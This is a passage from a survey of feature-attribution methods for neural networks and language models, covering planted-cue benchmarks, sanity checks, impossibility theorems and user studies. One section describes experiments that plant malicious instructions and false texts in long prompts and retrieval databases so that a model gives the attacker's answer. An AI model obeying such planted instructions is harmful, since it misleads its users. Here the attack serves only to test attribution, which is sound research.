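| The two possible rules | Correct without the example, first rule | Correct without the example, second rule | Erasure ranks the example first |
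|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the character at a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Judge by the verb, or by the type of noun | 100% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Look for an "-ing" verb, or for "The" at the start | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Look for an adjective, or for title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In the verb task, the model always followed the first rule when no example showed which rule was correct. The first rule was correct in half of the questions, so removing the decisive example from those questions did not change the answer. This left little for erasure to detect in them, which matches its score of about 50%.

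Ye and colleagues count these cases as failures of erasure. But if the model would have given the same answer without the example, a low score for the example may be faithful, even though the task requires it. A test like this should therefore confirm for each question that the example caused the answer. A strong default can't explain every failure, though, because the model had only a mild preference in the adjective task and erasure still scored 51.1%.

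The design also favours erasure because only one example can settle the rule, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

### False text in long prompts

A cue that appears several times is much harder to find by removing one part at a time. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted false or malicious text in a language model's input and kept the cases where the model gave the attacker's wrong answer. In one test, they inserted five copies of an instruction to output the wrong answer at random places in documents of about 11,000 words. In another, they added five false texts to a database from which a search program retrieved 50 texts for each question.

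Each method selected five passages or texts as the largest contributors to the wrong answer. The table gives each method's precision for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one collection of each kind.

| Method | Repeated instruction | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 6% | 11% |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 24% |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 74% |
| Shapley values, few random orders | 68% | 82% |
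| ContextCite, 500 random copies | 72% | 83% |
| Supplying each text alone | 94% | 87% |
| TracLLM | 94% | 89% |

Leave-one-out did badly because deleting one copy of the instruction left four others to produce the same answer. Supplying each text alone avoids this problem because each copy can produce the answer by itself. But this method fails when the answer depends on two texts together. In a test on GPT-4o mini, one planted text gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and another told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Supplying each text alone found 14% of these planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

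Like AttriBoT, TracLLM narrows its search from large groups of texts to single ones. To score a group, it measures how much adding the group to various sets of other texts raises the probability of the answer, and averages only the largest 20% of these increases. This helps with texts that matter only in combination with another text, because the many sets without that other text no longer lower the average. TracLLM also combines several scoring methods by taking the highest score.

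More computation can achieve much the same result. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of random orders for Shapley values from 5 to 20, the precision for the repeated instruction rose from 68% to 95%, but each answer then took about 31 minutes, compared with 7 for TracLLM.

The gradient norm did very well on BERT but was almost useless here. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long prompts. Their experiments also differed from the BERT ones in other ways, because they explained a whole response and added up the scores of every token in a passage. Whatever the reason, the method's success on short classification tasks did not carry over to long prompts.

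### Randomising the weights

Planting a cause takes time and often requires training a model. An easier check is to replace a model's learned weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. The random network has none of the model's misconceptions, so if "left" is equally red in both heatmaps, the colour can't be evidence of a misconception.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the layers of image classifiers one after another, starting from the output. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same picture however many layers they randomised. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any trained model.

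With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird. But the scores' signs changed so much that the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. Someone who judged only by eye, or who ignored the signs, could have mistaken the new heatmap for a valid explanation.

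A related test trains the same network design on shuffled labels, so the network has to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in such a network, even though the digit's shape was unrelated to its label.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a heatmap is correct. A program that used the model's weights to generate random scores would pass, since new weights would produce new scores. Failing them isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained model and produced a visibly different heatmap for a model with random weights. If an image has only one object, the outputs of two quite different models may both depend on it, so similar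 heatmaps may both be correct.

### Deleting the top-ranked words

Another common check is to delete the words with the highest scores, and many of the comparisons between attribution methods described earlier used it. Walker and Ewetz, for instance, used 500 examples from each of two datasets, and their method beat the alternative in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

Such results show which of two methods is better at finding influential words, but not how often the top word is the true cause. On easy tasks, they may not even show which method is better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that in deletion tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, several methods were competitive when a single passage contained the answer.

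Like leave-one-out, deletion can miss a word's effect when another word triggers the same error. It can also make a harmless word look responsible, because the gaps can make a prompt so unnatural that the answer changes for that reason alone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method called remove-and-retrain, which is meant to solve the problem of unnatural text. Researchers delete the top-ranked parts of every input in a dataset and train a new model on what remains. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted parts contained useful information. The original experiments repeated the training five times for each attribution method and each amount of deletion, which would be impractical for a large language model.

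Retraining brings its own problems:

- **Redundant information.** Accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information has gone. In an experiment with small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients were missing. The scores may have been poor, or the remaining pixels may have been enough.
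- **A different model.** The retrained model can learn to use other features. As Zhou and colleagues point out, if the original model used only one of two equally good cues, its replacement can use the other and do just as well. The test would then reject a correct heatmap.
- **Clues in the gaps.** A new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.
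- **A preference for blur.** *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test consistently favours blurry heatmaps. The photograph experiment showed the same effect. Smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its results to the level of the best methods, although smoothing adds no information about the model.

A newer proposal is to include deletions in the model's original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes such as masking and the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. Bastings and colleagues had found a hint that this matters. LIME usually worked better on BERT when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. They suspected this was because BERT's training data for the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask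 token.

### When methods disagree

In one film review that Bastings and colleagues examined, the gradient norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score. Gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used.

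*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had come across conflicts between explanation methods in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online study, people either settled these conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. Between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable, the median rank correlations were below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some disagreement is unavoidable because no method can have every property people want.

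Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do in the bench model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same parts and use the same baseline. If a method ranks the words differently each time it runs with the same settings, it is unstable.

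Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that the scores are right. On BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had identical precision for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. They probably picked the same tokens, but their precision was only 29–59%, so using one method to check the other would often have confirmed a mistake.

### When have the scores been accurate?

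Attribution has found planted causes more than 90% of the time when the cue was a few specific tokens or passages and the method suited how the cue worked. Leave-one-out suits a cue that appears once and whose removal changes the answer. If the same cue appears five times, researchers need a method that also tests prompts with most of the text missing. They have to test cues together if the cues work only in combination.

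Accuracy also depends on how directly the cue leads to the answer. Ye and colleagues repeated the adding-or-multiplying task with Gemma-2-27B-IT, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Erasure ranked the decisive example in its top two in only 17.4% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing, while the gradient norm did so in 37.6%. Erasure assigned 82% of its total score to the model's own reasoning, so the problem described earlier for long answers also occurs when the true cause is known.

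A method's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another, so Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a similar model that has to use a known cue, and check that their chosen method finds it before they analyse the real model. For the bench question, developers could fine-tune a copy of the model to subtract whenever a problem contains "left", and then test the method on long and short problems.

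### How closely do planted cues resemble misconceptions?

Most planted cues are more reliable than natural ones. Training strongly encourages a model to depend on a made-up token that always determines the label, whereas a real word like "left" only sometimes indicates subtraction.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used more realistic cues, actors' names in film reviews. They put one actor's name in a few positive training reviews and another's in a few negative ones, altering 0.3% of the training set. GPT-2 then classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% when they contained the name from the negative training reviews, so the name influenced the answer without fully determining it. In a separate experiment with rarer names, accuracy still fell by 4 points when only 80% of an actor's reviews had the matching label.

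Eshuijs and colleagues tested attribution by comparing the score of the bad actor's name with that of a random name in the same review. LIME and a new method based on attention heads distinguished the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method's success may partly depend on this task, because the team designed it after finding that certain heads responded to the planted names. Turning those heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that the heads were part of the cause.

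Other benchmarks use ordinary language without training a model on a false rule. *GECOBench* (2024) uses sentences in male, female and non-binary versions that differ only in their gendered words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses real sentences in which the subject determines the form of the verb. These texts are more natural, but a model might produce the right verb form for some other reason, so the correct heatmap is less certain.

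*AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic tests, so the true cause is certain, but the paper concedes that these tests may look primitive beside real data. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) introduces a benchmark for generated text and reports that its own method does best. Part of its evidence is agreement with human annotations, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

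The biggest difference is that many misconceptions have no trigger word. The rule "multiply the number of base-16 digits by four" applies to the whole number, and no single digit prompts the model to use it. Bastings and colleagues chose word-based shortcuts partly because they doubted people could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen heatmaps.

The false texts in long prompts cause real errors in an otherwise unmodified language model, but the false information comes from the prompt. Finding the text explains one wrong answer but doesn't identify a more general misconception, such as a tendency to obey any instruction that appears in a document.

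In all of these tests, the evaluators also knew which cue to look for, but a developer facing an unexplained error does not. Accuracy on natural misconceptions is therefore probably lower than in the best results with planted causes.

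## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Two models can have identical attribution scores for a question and still respond differently when someone edits it. The bench model used so far, in which the error needs both "left" and "how many", can be called the both-words model. In a new either-word model, one of them is enough to add the same 4 points. With A, B and C again standing for "left", "how many" and "in total", the contrastive targets are

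both-words: 4AB − C

either-word: 4(A + B − AB) − C.

| | Both-words model | Either-word model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of "left" | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of "how many" | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of "in total" | −1 | −1 |
| Target for the full question | 3 (answers 2) | 3 (answers 2) |
| Target without "left" | −1 (answers 8) | 3 (answers 2) |

In the either-word model, "left" adds 4 points if it is added before "how many" and nothing if it is added after. The order has the opposite effect in the both-words model, so "left" averages 2 points in both. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores. Yet deleting "left" corrects the answer in the both-words model and changes nothing in the either-word model.

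An exact Shapley calculation includes a run of the question without "left", so the researcher had the answer before averaging it away.

### From two models to a theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole family of methods. The journal PNAS published the paper in 2024. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

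- **Completeness:** as with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The either-word model illustrates linearity. Its target contains the terms 4A, 4B and −4AB. "Left" gets 4 points from 4A and −2 from −4AB, for a total of 2.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, while leave-one-out isn't complete.

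Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of a heatmap as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to know whether a model behaves in a certain way near a given input, for example whether deleting "left" would correct the answer. The test may use the scores, but not further runs of the model. Two numbers describe how reliable it is:

- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the test returns "yes" when "yes" is true.
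- **Specificity** is the probability that it returns "no" when "no" is true.

Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model in the class for which the test does worst. The theorem is that if the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any test based on complete and linear scores

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Guessing already gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. For example, a person who ignores the heatmap and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

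The two bench models show why a test based on the scores can't do better than this. Both models produce the scores 2, 2 and −1, so any such test must return "yes" with the same probability q for both. The correct answer is "yes" for the both-words model and "no" for the either-word model, so the test's sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

"Rich enough" is not a demanding condition. Bilodeau and colleagues call the classes they need "moderately rich", and neural networks easily qualify.

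### Why matching scores are easy to construct

The general proof relies on the fact that these scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input. Suppose a cue can vary in strength, from x = 0 in the baseline to x = 1 in the real prompt, and nothing else affects the target. Completeness then forces the cue's score to be g(1) − g(0), where g is the target. Here are two possible models:

g(x) = 2x

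g(x) = 6x − 4x².

The straight line and the curve both go from 0 to 2, so the cue scores 2 in both models. But at x = 1 the line has a slope of 2, while the curve has passed its peak and has a slope of −2. Raising the cue to 1.1 raises the target to 2.2 in the straight-line model and lowers it to 1.76 in the curved one.

The same construction works with many features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) adds a third common requirement, that a feature with no effect on the output must score zero. If a model uses only one feature, completeness and this requirement together give that feature the whole change in output from the baseline and give the others zero. By linearity, the scores for any sum of such one-feature functions are determined only by each function's values at the baseline and at the input.

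Someone who wants to defeat a test can choose how the model behaves near the input, then alter it elsewhere until its attribution scores match those of a model that behaves differently near the input. If the method uses a single baseline, changing the model's output at that baseline is enough. If it averages over many baseline inputs, as SHAP usually does, the average output over those inputs has to change.

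### Two conclusions that don't follow

A positive score does not show that strengthening the feature would raise the output. In the curved example, the cue scores 2, but strengthening it makes the error less likely.

Nor does a score of zero show that the model ignores a feature. Consider a third bench model, with the target

8AB − 4A − B.

The target is 3 for the full question, so the model answers 2. Adding "left" lowers the target by 4 when "how many" is absent and raises it by 4 when "how many" is present. These effects average to a Shapley value of 0 for "left", and "how many" gets all 3 points. A heatmap would therefore leave "left" uncoloured, even though deleting it from the full question lowers the target to −1 and corrects the answer. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines this kind of mismatch, including cases where a feature that matters for a prediction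 would rank below one that does not.

These objections concern how the scores are interpreted, not the arithmetic; a Shapley value of 0 is a correct average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that Shapley values solve a game-theory problem that doesn't match their proposed uses, and advised against them outside narrow settings where they have a clear meaning.

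### Is this only a worst case?

The theorem concerns what a test can guarantee for every model in a class, so it doesn't conflict with the planted-cause experiments, where attribution identified the cue more than 90% of the time in some settings. Trained models might rarely resemble the awkward constructions in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks trained on eight datasets, comparing what the scores implied with how the networks behaved. Tests based on SHAP and integrated gradients were often about as accurate as guessing. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, could do better when the question was about small changes to the input, which makes sense because it measures their effect directly. So the failures aren't confined to models built to cause them, but these experiments don't show how often they occur in large language models.

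Incomplete methods escape the theorem, but they have limits too. Leave-one-out distinguishes the both-words model from the either-word model because it gives "left" 4 points in one and 0 in the other. But it can't distinguish the either-word model from one that makes the same error whatever the wording, since both words score 0 in each. Deleting both words at once would distinguish those two. Each method is reliable for the change it measures but can mislead when someone uses it to predict the effect of a different change.

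### Assumptions that make scores informative

Restricting the class of possible models can make the scores useful again. In the one-cue example, suppose the slope of g can't change by more than β for each unit of x. The cue's score of 2 is the average slope between 0 and 1, so the slope at the input must be at least

2 − β/2.

If β is below 4, a score of 2 guarantees that slightly strengthening the cue raises the target. The curved model has a β of 8, so the lower limit on its slope at the input is −2, which equals its actual slope there.

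Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a more general version. Under mild conditions, any complete and linear method that gives unused features a score of zero produces scores equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear and is zero for a linear model. In the linear bench model 2A + 2B − C, for example, deleting "left" lowers the target by 2, as its score suggests.

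A language model may not be close to linear around a given prompt, but a researcher can roughly check this with the test recommended for ContextCite, which measures how well the fitted formula predicts the effects of deletions that were not used to fit it. A good fit supports predictions about similar deletions, but not about rewording the question or adding new text.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies which assumptions are enough to make several kinds of explanation informative. In its setup, a user knows what class the model belongs to and has seen the model's prediction for one input. An explanation counts as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

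| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| One altered input that gets a different label | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |

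Limiting a model's slopes is not enough on its own to make its gradients reliable. Even if the slopes are gentle, a tiny ripple in the function at the input can change the gradient there without changing the model's predictions elsewhere.

If one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of models, any finite number of them is too, because a flexible enough model can satisfy each one by changing its behaviour in a very small region. So combining heatmaps from many failures doesn't logically guarantee anything about the next prompt, even if fifty of them show "left" in red.

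But the last row of the table shows how strict this standard is. Even directly observing that an edited input gets a different label is uninformative about other inputs when the class is rich. By the same standard, no finite number of experiments would establish that a model subtracts when it sees "left". Günther and colleagues leave for later work the question of what a user could rule out with high probability instead of certainty. They also say that local explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging. Their proofs cover tabular data, not text.

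### Asking the model directly

A researcher who has a precise question can often answer it without attribution scores. Deleting "left" and running the model again answers the question that the Shapley values could not, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods once the task is defined.

Querying a model directly shows how it behaves on the prompts tried. Generalizing to a whole class of prompts requires a statistical argument. If deleting "left" corrects the answer in all of 59 prompts drawn at random from the class, the deletion probably works in at least 95% of the class, because a lower success rate would produce 59 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. This argument depends on random sampling and doesn't require the model to be simple.

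Attribution can still help by suggesting which words to delete, since testing every combination would take too many runs. The theorem limits what a researcher can conclude from the scores alone, but the suggestions don't need to be guaranteed correct if the researcher then tests them.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

A different impossibility result concerns groups of models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties when equally good models rely on correlated features to different degrees:

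- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

Suppose that in a set of subtraction problems, "left" and "remain" nearly always appear together, as in "Three birds left. How many remain?" Two copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, solve the problems equally well. One relies mostly on "left" and the other mostly on "remain". A complete ranking has to put one word first. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same word first for both copies, so it isn't faithful to the copy that relies mostly on the other word.

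This proof assumes only that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. The proof doesn't use correlation, but correlation makes the assumption more likely to hold. If two features are interchangeable in the data, and swapping their roles in a model gives another model of the same kind, the swapped model performs just as well but ranks the two features in the opposite order.

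Two highly correlated features can still have a stable importance ranking. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on measurements of breast tumours, using small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. Two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, every correlated pair had a stable ranking. The paper's summary that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" therefore fits only features of nearly equal importance.

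Instability was still common, appearing in 68% of the 77 public datasets in the paper's survey. In the tumour data, 37% of feature pairs swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons, though this fell to 23% when every model used the same training and test data. It is less clear how different two features must be for their order to settle. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effect, the swap rate was 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

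### What this means for one deployed model

The two theorems set different limits. Bilodeau and colleagues hold the model fixed and ask what can be inferred about its behaviour from its attribution scores. Caraker and colleagues assume that each model's scores are correct and ask whether one ranking can serve several models. Their introduction wrongly says the earlier theorem shows that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since Shapley values have both.

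A developer diagnosing one deployed model can give up stability, because the ranking only has to fit that model. The ranking theorem is then no obstacle. If a retrained copy produces a different heatmap, both may be right. In the example with "left" and "remain", the copy that relies on "left" would be more likely than the other to subtract on the bench question, which contains "left" but not "remain".

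Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of about 25 or more retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it would hide the deployed copy's dependence on "left". For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own scores with a warning about instability.

The warning matters when someone applies the diagnosis to another model. A new version may have learned to rely on a different word, so the developer has to repeat the diagnosis after retraining. An open model used as a stand-in for a closed one could rely on a different cue, even if both make the same mistakes on the original test. A claim that certain training data teach models to subtract when they see "left" requires evidence from several trained models.

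It is less clear how much language models vary in this way. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small older model, from five random seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. About 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". They call this evidence suggestive, because attention weights don't fit the assumptions behind their quantitative results and five runs are few. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between heatmaps from different training seeds. The networks were all accurate but may not have computed the same function, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what each one had learned.

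## Can attribution expose an error nobody suspected?

A developer who already suspects that the word "left" is causing errors needs a heatmap only to check whether the word scores highly. If it does, the developer can test the suspicion by deleting the word and rerunning the prompt. Without a suspicion, a developer has to look through heatmaps, notice that some highlighted word shouldn't matter, and think of a test. The experiments with planted cues were closer to the first task.

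Sometimes the developer knows about an error but not its cause, as when a model keeps failing addition problems. An error nobody knows about is worse. If the test data contain the same cue as the training data, a model that relies on that cue scores well, as the horse classifier did with its copyright tags.

### Wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help people notice a flaw comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

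They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
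|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. Both mistakes pointed to snow, and 12 students had thought of it without any help. Snow is also easy to see and name, and it is obviously not part of a wolf. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the other 13 students might have thought of snow on a second look.

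Another experiment in the same paper used a classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. The posts contained message headers and authors' names that revealed the correct label but were useless elsewhere. Many researchers had published classifiers with this problem, and participants in an earlier study had looked through many of the mistakes without noticing it.

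Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers LIME's explanations of ten posts at a time, and the workers marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. After three rounds of deleting the marked words and retraining, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers knew nothing about machine learning or the web pages, so the highlighted words helped them find a flaw that experts had missed.

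Even so, part of a message header looks out of place in a decision about religion. "Left" looks perfectly normal in a word problem.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task they tied one class to an irrelevant cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to every X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

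To verify that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They then measured the share of images that the model switched to the cue's class, which they call the spurious score. A model had to score above 0.85 to count as relying on a cue, and below 0.1 for every class and all three cues to count as "normal".

They then compared pairs of heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Each comparison corresponds to a different situation:

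- The known-cue score compares a cue-reliant model's heatmap, for an image with the cue, with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The unknown-cue score compares cue-reliant and normal models on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would alert a user to the problem.
- The false-alarm score compares normal and cue-reliant models on images with the cue. A high score is bad, because a sound model would look as if it had the flaw.

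These are the results for bone age:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

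All four methods marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, and none marked the blur. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm score. This fits its earlier failure in the randomisation tests, where it produced much the same picture whatever the network had learned.

False alarms were worst for dog breeds, where Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for the tag. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 for models that relied on the tag, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of model they had.

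The unknown-cue scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, yet three of the four scored below 0.4, so the two kinds of model produced different heatmaps. But two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. An engineer with only one model also has no normal model to compare it with, and would have to recognise that a heatmap is odd without a reference.

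The study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as ones with hospital tags. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the normal and cue-reliant models, so the user has to think of testing for tags to discover the reliance on them. The other kind, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, has a similar limitation because the user has to start from an image that contains the cue.

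### Do people notice the flaw?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, about possible irrelevant cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

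| What participants saw | Unwarned, normal model | Unwarned, cue-reliant model | Warned, normal model | Warned, cue-reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it, and even TCAV works only for visible cues. TCAV may be easier for people to use because it attaches a score to a named concept, whereas people reading a heatmap have to work out what a patch of colour means.

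The heatmaps seem to have made unwarned participants somewhat less confident in the flawed model. Those who saw them gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only its predictions, and the paper marks the result as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who feels neutral about a model might well deploy it.

### Information that people can't see

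Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations often contain the necessary information, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives a heatmap and predicts whether the model being explained relies on an irrelevant cue. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30.

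With integrated gradients, the score was 0.72–0.83 on one collection of shapes and 0.99–1.00 on the other. On the second collection, the classifier was almost always right even for images that didn't contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps to show that the model relied on the cue. Relying on a cue apparently changed how the models processed all the images.

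They also object to the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In an artificial test with a striped cue, heatmaps of pure noise got a known-cue score of 0.965, barely below the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. The score for unrelated heatmaps depends on the images, since Adebayo and colleagues report that unrelated pictures scored close to zero in their own checks. The scores therefore can't be compared across studies.

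However, the classifier was trained on heatmaps from 140 models, labelled by whether each model relied on the cue, and its test models relied on the same cue. The cue was unknown only in the sense that the classifier was given no description of it. An engineer with one model and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such training set. A harder test would train the classifier on square and stripe cues, then check whether it can recognise models that rely on noise.

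If flawed models were rare, most flags would be false alarms, as with the classifier for faulty reasoning steps. If one model in 20 relied on an irrelevant cue and the classifier correctly labeled about 80% of both flawed and sound models, only about one flag in six would be correct.

### Why unknown cues are easy to miss

The cue may not be in the examples that anyone inspects. Suppose a phrase that triggers an error appears in 2% of prompts. The chance that 30 randomly chosen prompts all lack it is

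0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

and a developer would need about 149 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Starting from wrong answers helps, since a phrase that causes errors will be more common among them. This only works once someone has noticed the errors.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example where even a wrong answer was not enough to reveal the model's misconception. The model had learned to rely on an artificial patch and misclassified an image that did not contain it. Grad-CAM, which highlights the influential regions of an image, could not show the patch because it was absent from that image. Finding the patch required tracing the prediction back to the training images.

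Attribution can sometimes reveal that a model relies on a cue even when the input lacks it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on car photographs with a small white square in the top left corner. It was right on 98.0% of test images with the square added and 63.0% of unaltered ones. On the unaltered images, the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler gradient method. Most people would be suspicious of heatmaps that keep highlighting an empty corner, but a word missing from a prompt has no fixed position to highlight.

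Other cues are present but have no clear location. Blur affects a whole background, and the equivalent in text might be a formal tone, a long prompt or an unusual layout. A heatmap would spread the effect of a formal tone thinly over dozens of words, and a reader would have to recognise what those words have in common.

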